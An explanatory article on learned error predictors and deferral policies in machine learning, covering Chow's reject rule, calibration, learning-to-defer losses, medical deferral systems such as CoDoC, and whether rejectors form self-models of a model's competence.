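# Learned error predictors and deferral policies as self-models of competence

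## What are error predictors and deferral policies?

An error predictor is a trained function that estimates the probability that a particular AI model's answer is wrong. A deferral policy is the rule by which a system hands some of its cases to a person or another model instead of answering them itself. Software that diagnoses skin lesions from photographs might use an error predictor to estimate the risk that each diagnosis is wrong, and a deferral policy to send the high-risk cases to a dermatologist. The model whose answers may be wrong is called the base model. The person or model that receives the deferred cases is called the expert, even though it can also be wrong. The rejector is the component that decides whether the base model or the expert answers each case.

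Engineers build error predictors and deferral policies because a model's average accuracy doesn't show which inputs it gets wrong. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) argues that in safety-critical uses, estimating when a model will err can matter as much as its average performance.

### Probabilities, calibration and AUROC

The simplest setting is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers output a probability for every class, and the system reports the class with the highest probability. Given a photograph of a mole, a classifier might output 0.85 for "benign" and 0.15 for "melanoma". Its answer would be "benign", with 0.85 as its confidence.

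Whether anyone should rely on that 0.85 depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, give the example of a system that puts an expert's chance of being correct at 70%. If the system is calibrated, the expert should be correct in about 70 of 100 such cases. The mole classifier can be tested the same way, by collecting 100 photographs on which its confidence was 0.85 and counting the correct diagnoses. If only 70 are correct, the classifier is overconfident. A common summary measure, the expected calibration error, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over all confidence levels.

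Well-calibrated confidence can still be useless for finding mistakes. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and assigns 0.9 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a measure from signal detection) measures how well scores make this distinction. For an error predictor, it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the correct answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, but it would ruin the calibration.

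### Chow's rule

The formal theory of handing cases over goes back to machines that read business documents. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, wrote in 1957 about recognising numerals printed in magnetic ink, in a paper that Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Poor printing and electrical noise distort the signal from each character, and a machine forced to guess may enter a wrong digit in the accounts without anyone noticing. Chow therefore assigned a loss to every possible outcome. The losses could differ between mistakes, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. Rejecting a character also carried a loss, though usually a much smaller one than misreading it. He then derived the machine with the lowest expected loss. It had one channel for each character and a "rejection channel", and it rejected a character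 whenever rejection had the lowest expected loss.

Later authors usually state the rule with simpler costs. A correct answer costs 0, a wrong one costs 1, and a rejection costs *c*, a number between 0 and 0.5. Let *p* be the highest class probability for some input. Answering then costs 1 − *p* on average, rejecting costs *c*, and rejection is cheaper whenever 1 − *p* is greater than *c*. Hence Chow's rule:

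reject when *p* < 1 − *c*.

With these costs, Chow's 1957 threshold reduces to the same expression. If *c* = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so the mole classifier answers at 0.85 but would reject at 0.75. At exactly 0.8, as Franc and colleagues point out, answering and rejecting have the same expected cost. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) counts that case as a rejection.

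Charoenphakdee and colleagues also point out that once a system has established that *p* is above 0.8, Chow's rule doesn't require it to know whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96. A rejector can therefore follow the rule perfectly without containing an accurate estimate of the probability of error, which limits what an observer can infer about its internal workings from good decisions alone.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are the true ones. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow showed that the optimum system's error rate can be calculated from how the share of rejected cases changes with the threshold. In principle, an engineer could therefore work out the error rate without labeled data. In a 1972 note, Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell found that this calculation underestimates the actual error for normal distributions whose parameters are estimated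 from samples. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed more generally that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for the different classes.

At *c* = 0.2, the overconfident mole classifier answers when its confidence is 0.85, because that is above the threshold. But it is right only 70% of the time at that confidence, so the average loss is 0.3 for answering, compared with 0.2 for rejecting.

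One way around this is to tune the threshold on data. Franc and colleagues proved that several common formulations of the problem lead to the same kind of strategy, whether the designer sets a penalty for each rejection, caps the error rate among answered cases or fixes the share of cases the system must answer. The system ranks inputs by expected loss and rejects those above a threshold. A score that puts the inputs in the right order is therefore enough, provided there are labelled cases for choosing the threshold. Ranking, which AUROC measures, matters in every design, while calibration matters most where the designer sets the threshold from the penalties alone.

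### A worked example

Suppose a base model would get 900 of 1,000 cases right on its own. A rejector flags 200 of the 1,000 cases for an expert. The model would get 120 of those 200 right, and the expert gets 170 right.

| | Cases | Base model right | Expert right | System right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the base model | 800 | 780 | – | 780 |
| Flagged for the expert | 200 | 120 | 170 | 170 |
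| Total | 1,000 | 900 | – | 950 |

Deferral raises the number of correct answers from 900 to 950. The rejector is not especially accurate about individual cases, since 120 of the 200 answers it flags are right. Deferral still helps because the flagged fifth of the cases contains 80 of the model's 100 errors, which leaves an error rate of 2.5% on the other 800.

The expert doesn't need to be better than the model overall. An expert who is right 85% of the time on every kind of case would get 850 of the 1,000 cases right alone, 50 fewer than the model, yet the pair gets 950 right. If the 200 flagged cases were chosen at random, the total would fall to about 890, because the model would have been right on about 180 of them and the expert would be right on only 170.

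Deferral also takes the expert's time. The expert looks at 200 cases to add 50 correct answers, so if one consultation costs more than a quarter of what one error costs, the system does better when the model answers every case itself. The gain depends on the expert's accuracy too. If the expert were right on only 110 of the same 200 cases, the total number of correct answers would fall to 890, even though the rejector had flagged the same cases and predicted the model's errors equally well.

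### Reading a score and training a predictor

A developer can flag likely errors by setting a threshold on the base model's highest class probability, without training anything new. Such a system has a deferral policy but no separate error predictor. Its confidence score is a by-product of training the model to classify correctly.

Alternatively, the developer runs the base model on cases with known answers, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains a function to predict the marks on new cases. In Franc and colleagues' version, the function learns by regression to predict the base model's loss on each input. It needs only examples of inputs and losses, not access to the model's internals.

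A learned error predictor can catch some mistakes that a model makes with high confidence. Suppose a mole classifier gives high probabilities to "benign" on a rare type of melanoma that it nearly always misses. Checking for low confidence would not catch those cases, but a predictor trained on a record of the classifier's errors can learn to flag them if the record contains enough examples. However, the record covers only the kinds of case that someone has checked, and it goes out of date when the developer retrains the base model.

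### From the reject option to learning to defer

Chow's theory gave every rejection the same fixed penalty, whatever happened to the character afterwards. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected in *Predict Responsibly* that a rejected case usually goes to someone who has strengths and weaknesses too. Their example is a melanoma detector that does badly on amelanocytic (non-pigmented) melanoma. A pure rejection rule passes such cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting this type, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Where the doctor knows an illness well, the model should defer more often than its own uncertainty would suggest.

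Madras and colleagues called their alternative learning to defer. It trains the rejector on the performance of the whole system, replacing the fixed penalty for rejection with the expert's expected loss on each case. They proved that the older approach is the special case in which the expert does equally well on every input. Verma and Nalisnick illustrate the difference with a self-driving car. A car with a reject option hands control to the human whenever its confidence is low, such as on a winding road, while a car that has learned to defer does so only where it predicts that the human will drive better. Learning to defer also requires records of the expert's decisions, in addition to the correct answers. Madras and colleagues found such records hard to get and ran their experiments on partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers. The gains in accuracy and fairness that they report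 are therefore evidence that the method works as designed, but weaker evidence about how it would perform in real clinics or courts.

In joint training, developers fit the base model and the rejector together, which allows the base model to specialise in the cases it will keep. In post-hoc training, they leave the base model fixed and fit only the rejector or error predictor. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, consider post-hoc training especially important now because retraining a large pretrained model can be prohibitively expensive. They restate Chow's rule for this setting as deferring when the base model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of consulting the expert. In the worked example, the base model's error rate on the flagged cases is 40% and the expert's is 15%, so deferring is worthwhile if a consultation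 costs at most a quarter of an error, the same limit as before.

The expert in a deferral system is often another model. Soen and colleagues describe strong demand for systems where a small model handles the easy inputs and only the difficult ones go to a larger model. Confidence thresholds are a natural first approach, but they can fail when the experts are specialists or the inputs change after training.

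A language model that writes free text has no short list of classes whose highest probability a rejector could compare with 1 − *c*. The developer may build a separate error predictor that scores each answer, or may train the model itself to ask for help in some situations. In either case, a customer-service assistant that transfers a conversation to a human employee follows a deferral policy. The two designs can behave alike, even if only one contains a component that estimates the chance of error.

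### Self-models of competence

Chow's reading machine had a rejection channel that measured how ambiguous the ink was, so it would be odd to say the machine had a model of itself. A component trained on a particular network's mistakes is a more serious candidate for a self-model, because it learns to predict where that network goes wrong. One could argue that a system with such a component does have a model of itself, since it carries information about its own limits and acts on it. One could also argue that the component has only learned which inputs are hard in general, and that the network's errors were an indirect way of finding this out.

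Suppose a developer takes an error predictor that shares the base model's internal layers and replaces it with a separately trained network that flags the same 200 cases. The total is still 950, and users would notice no difference, but the change may matter for whether the system has a self-model. The new network predicts the base model's failures, not its own, which seems to remove the "self". Yet the two networks still form one product, which as a whole withholds answers where it tends to fail. Which description is right matters in practice to developers who want to avoid building self-monitoring into AI.

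As a working definition, a system has a self-model of competence if it holds and uses a representation of what it can and cannot do reliably. Rival definitions differ on whether an internal state that merely correlates with failure is enough.

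## What does training make a rejector represent?

A rejector can contribute to a self-model of competence only if it represents something about the base model's failures. One way to investigate whether it does is to calculate what a perfectly trained rejector would output on each input, which is possible for the usual losses in learning to defer. If that output would be the same whatever mistakes the base model made, training doesn't push the rejector to represent those mistakes. The calculation doesn't show how a network arrives at its output, and real networks only approximate the ideal, but it narrows down what the output could represent.

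### The system loss

Let *x* be an input, *y* its correct label, *h*(*x*) the base model's answer and *m* the expert's answer. The rejector outputs *r*(*x*) = 0 to let the base model answer and *r*(*x*) = 1 to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the loss of the whole system on one case as

1[*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*] × 1[*r*(*x*) = 0] + 1[*m* ≠ *y*] × 1[*r*(*x*) = 1],

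where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The system pays for the base model's error when the base model answers and for the expert's error when it defers. Averaged over all cases, the loss is the system's error rate. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, the base model made 20 errors on the cases it kept and the expert made 30 on the cases it received, so the average loss was 0.05.

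Mozannar and Sontag allow the expert to use information that is missing from *x*. A dermatologist can examine the mole and ask about family history, while the classifier has only the photograph. An expert can therefore do better than the best possible classifier of photographs.

### The joint optimum

If the developer can choose any base model and any rejector, the choice at one input doesn't affect the loss at another, so one can find the best decision for each input separately.

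If the base model answers with label *k*, the expected loss is 1 − P(*y* = *k* | *x*), the probability that *k* is wrong for inputs like *x*. The most probable label makes this as small as possible. If the system defers, the expected loss is 1 − P(*m* = *y* | *x*), the probability that the expert is wrong. Comparing the two gives the joint optimum:

- the base model answers with the label that has the highest P(*y* = *k* | *x*);
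- the rejector defers when P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max P(*y* = *k* | *x*), where the maximum is over the labels *k*.

The highest label probability measures how far the input settles the correct label, which is a fact about the world, while the other quantity is a fact about the expert. The rule has no term for the base model's faults because the derivation also chose the best possible base model, which has no avoidable faults. That model still makes errors. If 30% of the moles that look a certain way in photographs are melanomas, every classifier of photographs will be wrong on at least 30% of them.

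### The post-hoc optimum

In post-hoc training the base model is fixed, and its expected loss is 1 − P(*h*(*x*) = *y* | *x*), whether or not *h*(*x*) is the most probable label. If consulting the expert is free, the best rejector therefore defers when

P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ P(*h*(*x*) = *y* | *x*).

*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves a version of this result for any fixed model and any limit on the share of cases that humans can take. The best policy defers when the model's expected loss on an input exceeds the human's by more than a threshold, which depends on the limit.

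The post-hoc rule differs from the joint rule only in using P(*h*(*x*) = *y* | *x*) instead of the highest label probability. The gap between these two numbers is the avoidable part of the base model's error. If the most probable label has probability 0.95 and the model predicts a label whose probability is 0.05, the model's error rate on such inputs is 0.95. Of this, 0.05 comes from the ambiguity of the input and 0.90 from the model's choice of a less probable label.

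### An example with three types of input

Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, three types of input are equally common, and the expert is right 80% of the time on each type. Each rule's accuracy on each type is in brackets.

| Input type | Probability that label 1 is correct | Fixed model's answer | Fixed model's accuracy | Post-hoc rule | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | model answers (0.90) | model answers 1 (0.90) |
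| B | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | defer (0.80) | model answers 1 (0.95) |
| C | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 | defer (0.80) | defer (0.80) |
| Average | | | 0.50 | 0.833 | 0.883 |

The post-hoc rejector defers types B and C, while the joint optimum defers only C. Type B is the easiest of the three, since the label is almost always 1, but the fixed model has learned the wrong answer to it. Type C is hard for any model, so both rules defer it.

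The two rejectors are not interchangeable. Attached to the fixed model, the joint rejector would keep the wrong answers on B, and accuracy would fall to 0.583. Attached to the ideal base model, the post-hoc rejector would send B to the expert unnecessarily, and accuracy would be 0.833 instead of 0.883.

### The softmax loss

Developers can't train a network by gradient descent on the system loss, because the loss counts errors and a tiny change in the network's scores usually changes no decision. The count therefore doesn't show which way to adjust the scores. Developers instead minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it over all possible functions leads to the same decisions as minimising the original loss.

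Mozannar and Sontag found a consistent surrogate by treating deferral as one more class. For a task with *K* labels, the network produces *K* + 1 scores, and a softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. If *p*(*y*) is the probability on the correct label and *p*(defer) the probability on the extra class, the loss on one case is

−log *p*(*y*) − 1[*m* = *y*] × log *p*(defer).

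When the expert is wrong, only the first term remains, which is the ordinary classification loss. When the expert is right, the loss rewards probability on both the correct label and deferring. At test time, the system defers if the "defer" class has the highest score.

To see why this works, write *a* for the expert's accuracy on inputs like *x*. The average loss on such inputs is a weighted sum of negative logarithms, with weight P(*y* = *k* | *x*) on each label and weight *a* on deferring. The weights add up to 1 + *a*, and a sum of this kind is smallest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights. Hence, at the optimum,

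*p*(*k*) = P(*y* = *k* | *x*) / (1 + *a*) and *p*(defer) = *a* / (1 + *a*).

Dividing every entry by 1 + *a* doesn't change which is largest, so the decisions are those of the joint optimum. For type A, the probabilities are 0.5 for label 1, 0.056 for label 0 and 0.444 for deferring, so the system answers 1. For type C, they are 0.306, 0.25 and 0.444, so it defers. The defer probability is the same in both cases because the expert is equally good at both types, so the decisions differ only because the label probabilities do.

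Solving the second equation for *a* recovers the expert's accuracy from the defer probability *p*:

*a* = *p* / (1 − *p*).

In the example, 0.444 / 0.556 gives 0.8, as it should. An expert's accuracy can't exceed 1, so *p* should never exceed one half. But a softmax output can take any value between 0 and 1, and if a trained network puts 0.6 on deferring, the formula gives an accuracy of 1.5.

Verma and Nalisnick trained a system on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others. On 39.4% of the test images, the system's implied estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 1. Even after they rounded those values down to 1, the expected calibration error was 7.58%. Using *p* itself as the estimate was worse, with errors above 30%. These results are consistent with Mozannar and Sontag's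 proof, which concerns decisions at the exact optimum. A system can defer sensibly even when its implied estimate of the expert's accuracy is above 1.

### The one-vs-all loss

Verma and Nalisnick's repair replaces the single choice among *K* + 1 classes with *K* + 1 separate yes-or-no questions. Each label has a score *g*(*k*) for the question of whether *k* is correct, and a further score *g*(defer) answers the question of whether the expert is right. Let φ(*s*) = log(1 + e^(−*s*)), which is close to 0 when *s* is large and positive and grows as *s* becomes negative. The loss on one case is the sum of

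- φ(*g*(*y*)) for the correct label;
- φ(−*g*(*k*)) for every other label *k*;
- φ(*g*(defer)) if the expert was right, or φ(−*g*(defer)) if the expert was wrong.

The estimate of the expert's accuracy is now 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*(defer))), which lies between 0 and 1 for any score. On the same CIFAR-10 task, the calibration error fell to 3.01%, and the system's accuracy was comparable to the softmax version's. The loss is also consistent. But the system no longer gives label probabilities that add up to 1, only an estimate for the most likely label.

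In the one-vs-all loss, the defer score is trained on whether the expert was right or wrong in each case. The base model's mistakes don't enter that part of the loss. The defer score is therefore a model of the expert's competence, and the system decides whether to defer by comparing it with the top label score.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, separate the two quantities even more cleanly by using a softmax over the labels alone and an independent yes-or-no output for each expert. They prove that a perfectly trained network of this kind outputs exactly the label probabilities and the experts' accuracies. Such a network does contain an estimate of its own chance of error, which is 1 minus the top label probability, but it gets that estimate by classifying the input, as an ordinary classifier does.

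### Only post-hoc training targets a particular model's mistakes

Suppose the fixed model in the example had answered 1 on type B instead of 0. The correct post-hoc decision on B would change from deferring to answering, even though the inputs, labels and expert stayed the same. The joint optimum would not change. So the post-hoc target carries information about one particular model, while the joint target does so about the task and the expert.

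This strengthens the case for treating post-hoc rejectors as models of the base model's competence, but the case is still modest. A post-hoc rejector could learn only that inputs of type B should go to the expert. Its output would then depend on the base model's faults only because the developer used those faults to label its training data. The loss doesn't determine whether such a rejector represents the base model as failing on type B or just represents type B as a reason to defer.

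### Limited capacity blurs the contrast

The joint rule has no term for the base model's faults because it assumes the base model can be any function. Real models come from limited families, such as networks of a certain size, so some faults are unavoidable.

Suppose there is a fourth equally common type, D, on which label 0 is correct with probability 0.95, and that the available base models can't tell B from D, so they must give both the same answer. A model that answers 0 is nearly always right on D and wrong on B, and the reverse is true of a model that answers 1. If the rejector can tell the two types apart, the best system keeps the type its base model gets right and defers the other. Either way, the system's accuracy is 0.8625. Which type the rejector should defer therefore depends entirely on which mistake the base model makes, even though the developer trained the rejector and base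 model together.

This follows from Okati and colleagues' proof that the post-hoc rule gives the best policy for any fixed model, including the one that joint training produces. A jointly optimal rejector therefore follows the post-hoc rule for its own base model, as long as the rejector is flexible enough. With unlimited capacity, the base model always gives the most probable label, and the post-hoc rule becomes the joint one.

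Okati and colleagues' training method alternates between working out which cases the human should take and retraining the model on the rest. During training, it uses the correct labels to determine whether the human or the model did better on each case. New cases come without labels, so after the last round the method trains a separate network to imitate the decisions of the optimal policy for the finished model. The rejector therefore learns from the record of a fixed model, even though the overall procedure is joint.

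Mozannar and Sontag give an example of how joint training helps when the base model has limited capacity. The data contain a majority group, which the expert classifies perfectly, and a minority group. The base model can only draw a straight boundary between labels. Training it alone fits that boundary to both groups, and the result suits neither. The best solution is to fit the boundary to the minority group and defer the majority group to the expert. The base model may then be useless on the majority group, so the rejector has to identify where the base model is no longer competent.

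The test of this idea used 200 trials on synthetic data with linear models. One version of the loss left out the label term for cases the expert got right, so that the base model could focus on the others. Systems trained with it were on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate (95% confidence interval 3.71 to 9.06) than a baseline that trained the classifier separately and deferred whenever a model of the expert was more confident. They also matched a system that had been told which group each case belonged to. The version with the consistency proof, which kept the cases the expert got right at full weight, did no better than the baseline.

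The proof doesn't help here because, as *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) points out, such guarantees concern the best function among all measurable functions. In *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) prove bounds that account for the chosen family of models. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proposes a loss with a guarantee for limited families, provided that some classifier and rejector pair in the family makes no errors. When the expert is right, this loss depends on *p*(*y*) + *p*(defer), so a high probability of deferring is enough for a low loss, and the base model doesn't have to learn the case too.

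Experiments on real data provide less direct evidence for the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who was perfect on some classes and guessed on the others. The ideal rejector for this setting defers exactly the images from the expert's classes, whatever the base model's confidence. A jointly trained system still scored 1.94 points higher on average than a rejector trained to do this. They argue that ignoring the base model's confidence is a mistake when the model and its training data are limited. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only accuracy and the share of cases kept, so we can't tell from it what the rejector represented.

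*Learning to Complement Humans* (2020) found that joint training helped more when model capacity was limited. On CAMELYON16, a medical imaging task, it improved a one-layer model by up to 20%. But in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022), training the classifier first and then the rejector gave better results when the expert had labelled less than half of the data, because the classifier could still learn from all of it.

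Joint training can also create faults in the base model. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends the softmax calculation to several experts, where the divisor becomes 1 plus the sum of their accuracies. On type A, where the two labels have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, three experts who are each right 80% of the time give a divisor of 3.4. The training targets for the labels shrink to 0.265 and 0.029, so the gap between them falls from 0.8 to about 0.24. This doesn't change the ideal decisions, but it makes the labels harder for a real network to learn.

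Liu and colleagues demonstrated this on ImageNet with simulated experts on different dog breeds. Each new expert increased the experts' combined ability, but the classifier got worse, and eventually so did the whole system. A rejector in such a system has to work around weaknesses that the joint loss produced. A penalty for each deferral can cause similar underfitting with a single expert. One remedy that Liu and colleagues describe for that case is a post-hoc estimator.

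### The base model and the expert have the same role

The post-hoc rule compares the expert's accuracy with the base model's. Swapping the two would reverse each decision but leave the form of the rule unchanged, so the rejector's target does not single out the base model as the system's "own" part. If a rejector counts as having a model of the base model's competence, there is equally good reason to say it has a model of the expert's.

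This is clearest in systems with several experts. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) derives a rule that gives each case to whichever candidate, the classifier or one of the experts, is most likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag trained a network to predict the expert's errors alone. They had expert answers for only a small part of their data and used the network's predictions to fill in the rest. Their simulated expert was based on human annotators, so the network was a model of human mistakes rather than of the system itself.

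With a single expert, cases where the model and the expert are both right or both wrong don't affect the choice of rejector, because the loss is the same whether or not the rejector defers. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that post-hoc training therefore reduces to ordinary classification on the cases where exactly one of them is right. In those cases, the model is wrong whenever the expert is right, so a detector of the model's failures and a detector of the expert's successes would get identical training signals.

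Post-hoc losses from 2026 build the comparison between the base model and the expert into the score. Soen and colleagues imagine two reweighted copies of the data, one favouring cases the base model handles well and the other favouring cases the expert handles well. They train a scorer to tell which copy an input is more likely to come from, and the system defers when the input looks more typical of the expert's copy.

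In one limiting case they analyse, each copy contains only the cases its owner got right. The score then depends on the difference between the two accuracies divided by their sum. In the example, this ratio is 0.059 for type A, −0.882 for B and −0.185 for C, so a threshold at zero defers B and C, as the post-hoc rule requires. But a model that is right 45% of the time beside an expert who is right 40% of the time would also score 0.059, so the score shows which of them is more likely to be right on a case but not how likely either is to be right.

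An older approach, which Soen and colleagues use as a baseline, trains the scorer to predict 1 when only the model is right, −1 when only the expert is right and 0 otherwise. Its ideal output is the model's accuracy minus the expert's, so it has the same ambiguity. But if the expert is equally accurate on every input, as in the A, B and C example, both scores rise and fall with the base model's accuracy. The rejector is then an error predictor with a threshold, much as Chow's rule is a threshold on confidence. If the expert's accuracy varies or drifts over time, the correct output changes even when the base model doesn't.

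How much the comparison matters in practice depends on the setting. Soen and colleagues tested their method on image classification, where a small network deferred to a larger one. On clean data, thresholding the small network's confidence worked about as well as the learned scorers. When the larger network was trained on few examples outside a speciality, the confidence threshold failed badly on one medical dataset. The plain-difference baseline did well there but failed on another, possibly because it tends to overfit.

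### Predicting before or after the answer

What a predictor has to represent also depends on whether it receives the base model's answer as an input. If it does, it only has to judge whether that answer is correct for the given input. For type B and the answer 0, the right estimate is 0.05, whether the answer came from the base model, another model or a person. An ideal predictor of this kind needs to know about the world but not about the base model.

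A predictor that runs before the model answers needs more than knowledge of the world. Someone who knows only that label 1 is correct for 95% of type B inputs would expect a competent model to do very well on them. To predict that this model has only a 0.05 probability of being correct, the predictor must also anticipate that it will answer 0.

When the model is a fixed function of the input, a large enough predictor could in principle predict the answer by repeating the model's computation. But language models often sample their answers at random, and a predictor for any model that does so has to weight each possible answer by its probability. If the model answers 0 to type B 80% of the time and 1 otherwise, its expected accuracy is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23.

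The distinction is less sharp for predictors with limited knowledge. A predictor that can't judge an X-ray diagnosis may still have learned that this model is usually right about chest X-rays, and it can rely on that record instead of medical knowledge. It then uses the answer mainly as evidence from a source of known reliability, so information about the particular model helps even after the answer is available.

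Most deferral systems combine the two situations. In a cascade, a small model passes difficult cases to a larger one. The rejector can read the small model's output, but as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains, consulting the larger model before deciding would defeat the purpose of the cascade. The rejector must therefore predict the larger model's behaviour from the small model's output alone. If that behaviour is hard to predict, a learned rule may behave like a plain confidence threshold. In such a system, the rejector needs a model of the larger model more than it needs one of the small model.

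A router that assigns each case before anyone has answered must predict how every candidate will perform. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies routers that also choose what extra information to obtain for the chosen expert. The method picks one candidate as a reference and trains the router to estimate the probability that the reference will be wrong. The method then estimates how often each other option fails when the reference succeeds and when the reference fails. If the reference is wrong 20% of the time, and another option is wrong in 10% of the cases where the reference succeeds and 60% of those where it fails, the other option's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. The router thus contains an explicit estimate of the reference's chance of failure before the reference has produced anything. In the experiments,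 Montreuil and colleagues chose the reference by its results on development data, but any of the fixed candidates could fill the role.

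## How are error predictors built, and what information do they read?

What a predictor can learn about a base model also depends on the information it receives. Some predictors receive only the base model's output score. Others read the base model's activations (the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer) or share its weights (the parameters set during training). Assessors are separate from the base model and usually read only the input.

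### Output only: CoDoC

Hospitals often use diagnostic software that they can't modify, either because regulators require a fixed version or because the manufacturer keeps its workings private. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; later published in *Nature Medicine*) describes CoDoC, a deferral system for such software. CoDoC leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a rule that uses only the classifier's score to determine whether to accept its answer or pass the case to a clinician. Fitting the rule requires three facts about each past case: the classifier's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis, which might come from a biopsy. The medical images aren't needed (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*).

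The classifier reports disease when its score is above a threshold called the operating point. When the score is below this threshold, deferring to the clinician changes the outcome only if the clinician reports disease. Deferring then corrects a missed diagnosis if the patient is ill and creates a false alarm if the patient is healthy. When the score is above the threshold, deferring changes the outcome only if the clinician finds no disease. Deferring then removes a false alarm if the patient is healthy and causes a missed diagnosis if the patient is ill.

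CoDoC estimates how often each of these changes happens at each score. It converts these frequencies into gains and losses in sensitivity (the share of ill patients the system identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), weighted by which matters more to the clinic. It defers at scores where the weighted total is positive.

Suppose the operating point is 0.5 and sensitivity and specificity have equal weight. Scores near 0.4 cover 2% of all cancers and 3% of all healthy patients, and the clinician detects half of these cancers and raises a false alarm for a tenth of these healthy patients. Deferring these cases to the clinician raises sensitivity by 1 percentage point and lowers specificity by 0.3 points, so CoDoC defers. Scores near 0.05 cover 1% of the cancers and 60% of the healthy patients. If the clinician detects 40% of these cancers and raises a false alarm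 for 3% of these healthy patients, deferring raises sensitivity by 0.4 points but lowers specificity by 1.8 points, so CoDoC keeps the classifier's answer.

A simpler method would try many pairs of thresholds and keep the pair that works best on past cases. But because screening data contain few cancers, many pairs tie for best. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which usually leaves one clear boundary. Dvijotham and colleagues found almost no difference between the methods where past cases were plentiful, but CoDoC did better on a US mammography dataset with only 26 cancers available for fitting.

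The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Two readers normally examine each mammogram there, and a third opinion may settle disagreements. With CoDoC deferring some cases to this process, sensitivity was about the same as with the process alone, while specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities imply a drop from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women, which is closer to a fifth.

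These tests replayed historical records, and no clinic used the system. The clinicians in those records were reading ordinary caseloads, and their accuracy might change if they received only the cases that were difficult for a classifier.

Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to five commercial tuberculosis classifiers that had read chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka. For three of them, CoDoC raised specificity by between 1.7 and 5.0 points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. For the two strongest, it did not significantly improve on the classifier alone. To find out why, the team let the rule defer on up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted it directly to the test cases, which a normal evaluation would not allow. The improvement was still close to zero, so no rule that uses only the score could have helped much. A rule that also used the X-rays might have done better,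 because two images can have the same score while only one of them is easy for a radiologist.

A single score can still carry some information about where a classifier is weak. CoDoC deferred more often for women over 70, a group in which the mammography classifier had lower specificity than the human reader. CoDoC had no access to age, so these women's scores must have fallen in the deferral range more often. It represents how the classifier's accuracy compares with the clinicians' at each score, so it can't distinguish between patients who have the same score. The post-hoc methods that Soen and colleagues proposed in 2026 remove this limit by training a scorer on the input itself.

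### Activations: ConfidNet

An error predictor can use more information if its developer has access to the base model's internals. The early layers of an image classifier, its encoder, turn the pixels into a list of features, and the last layers turn the features into class probabilities. The features may contain signs of a likely error that are lost in the probabilities. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, built a small network, ConfidNet, that reads these features and estimates how much to trust the classifier's answer.

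One way to build an error predictor starts by replacing the usual confidence score, the classifier's highest class probability, with the probability it gives to the true class. The highest probability is large by construction, even when the answer is wrong. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph 0.8 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat". Its confidence is 0.8 whichever animal the photograph shows. The true-class probability separates the right answer from the wrong one, because it is 0.8 if the animal is a dog and 0.1 if it is a cat.

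With *K* classes, the true-class probability comes with two guarantees:

- Above 1/2, the answer is right, because the remaining classes share less than 1/2 between them.
- Below 1/*K*, the answer is wrong, because the probabilities add up to 1 and some other class must therefore be above 1/*K*.

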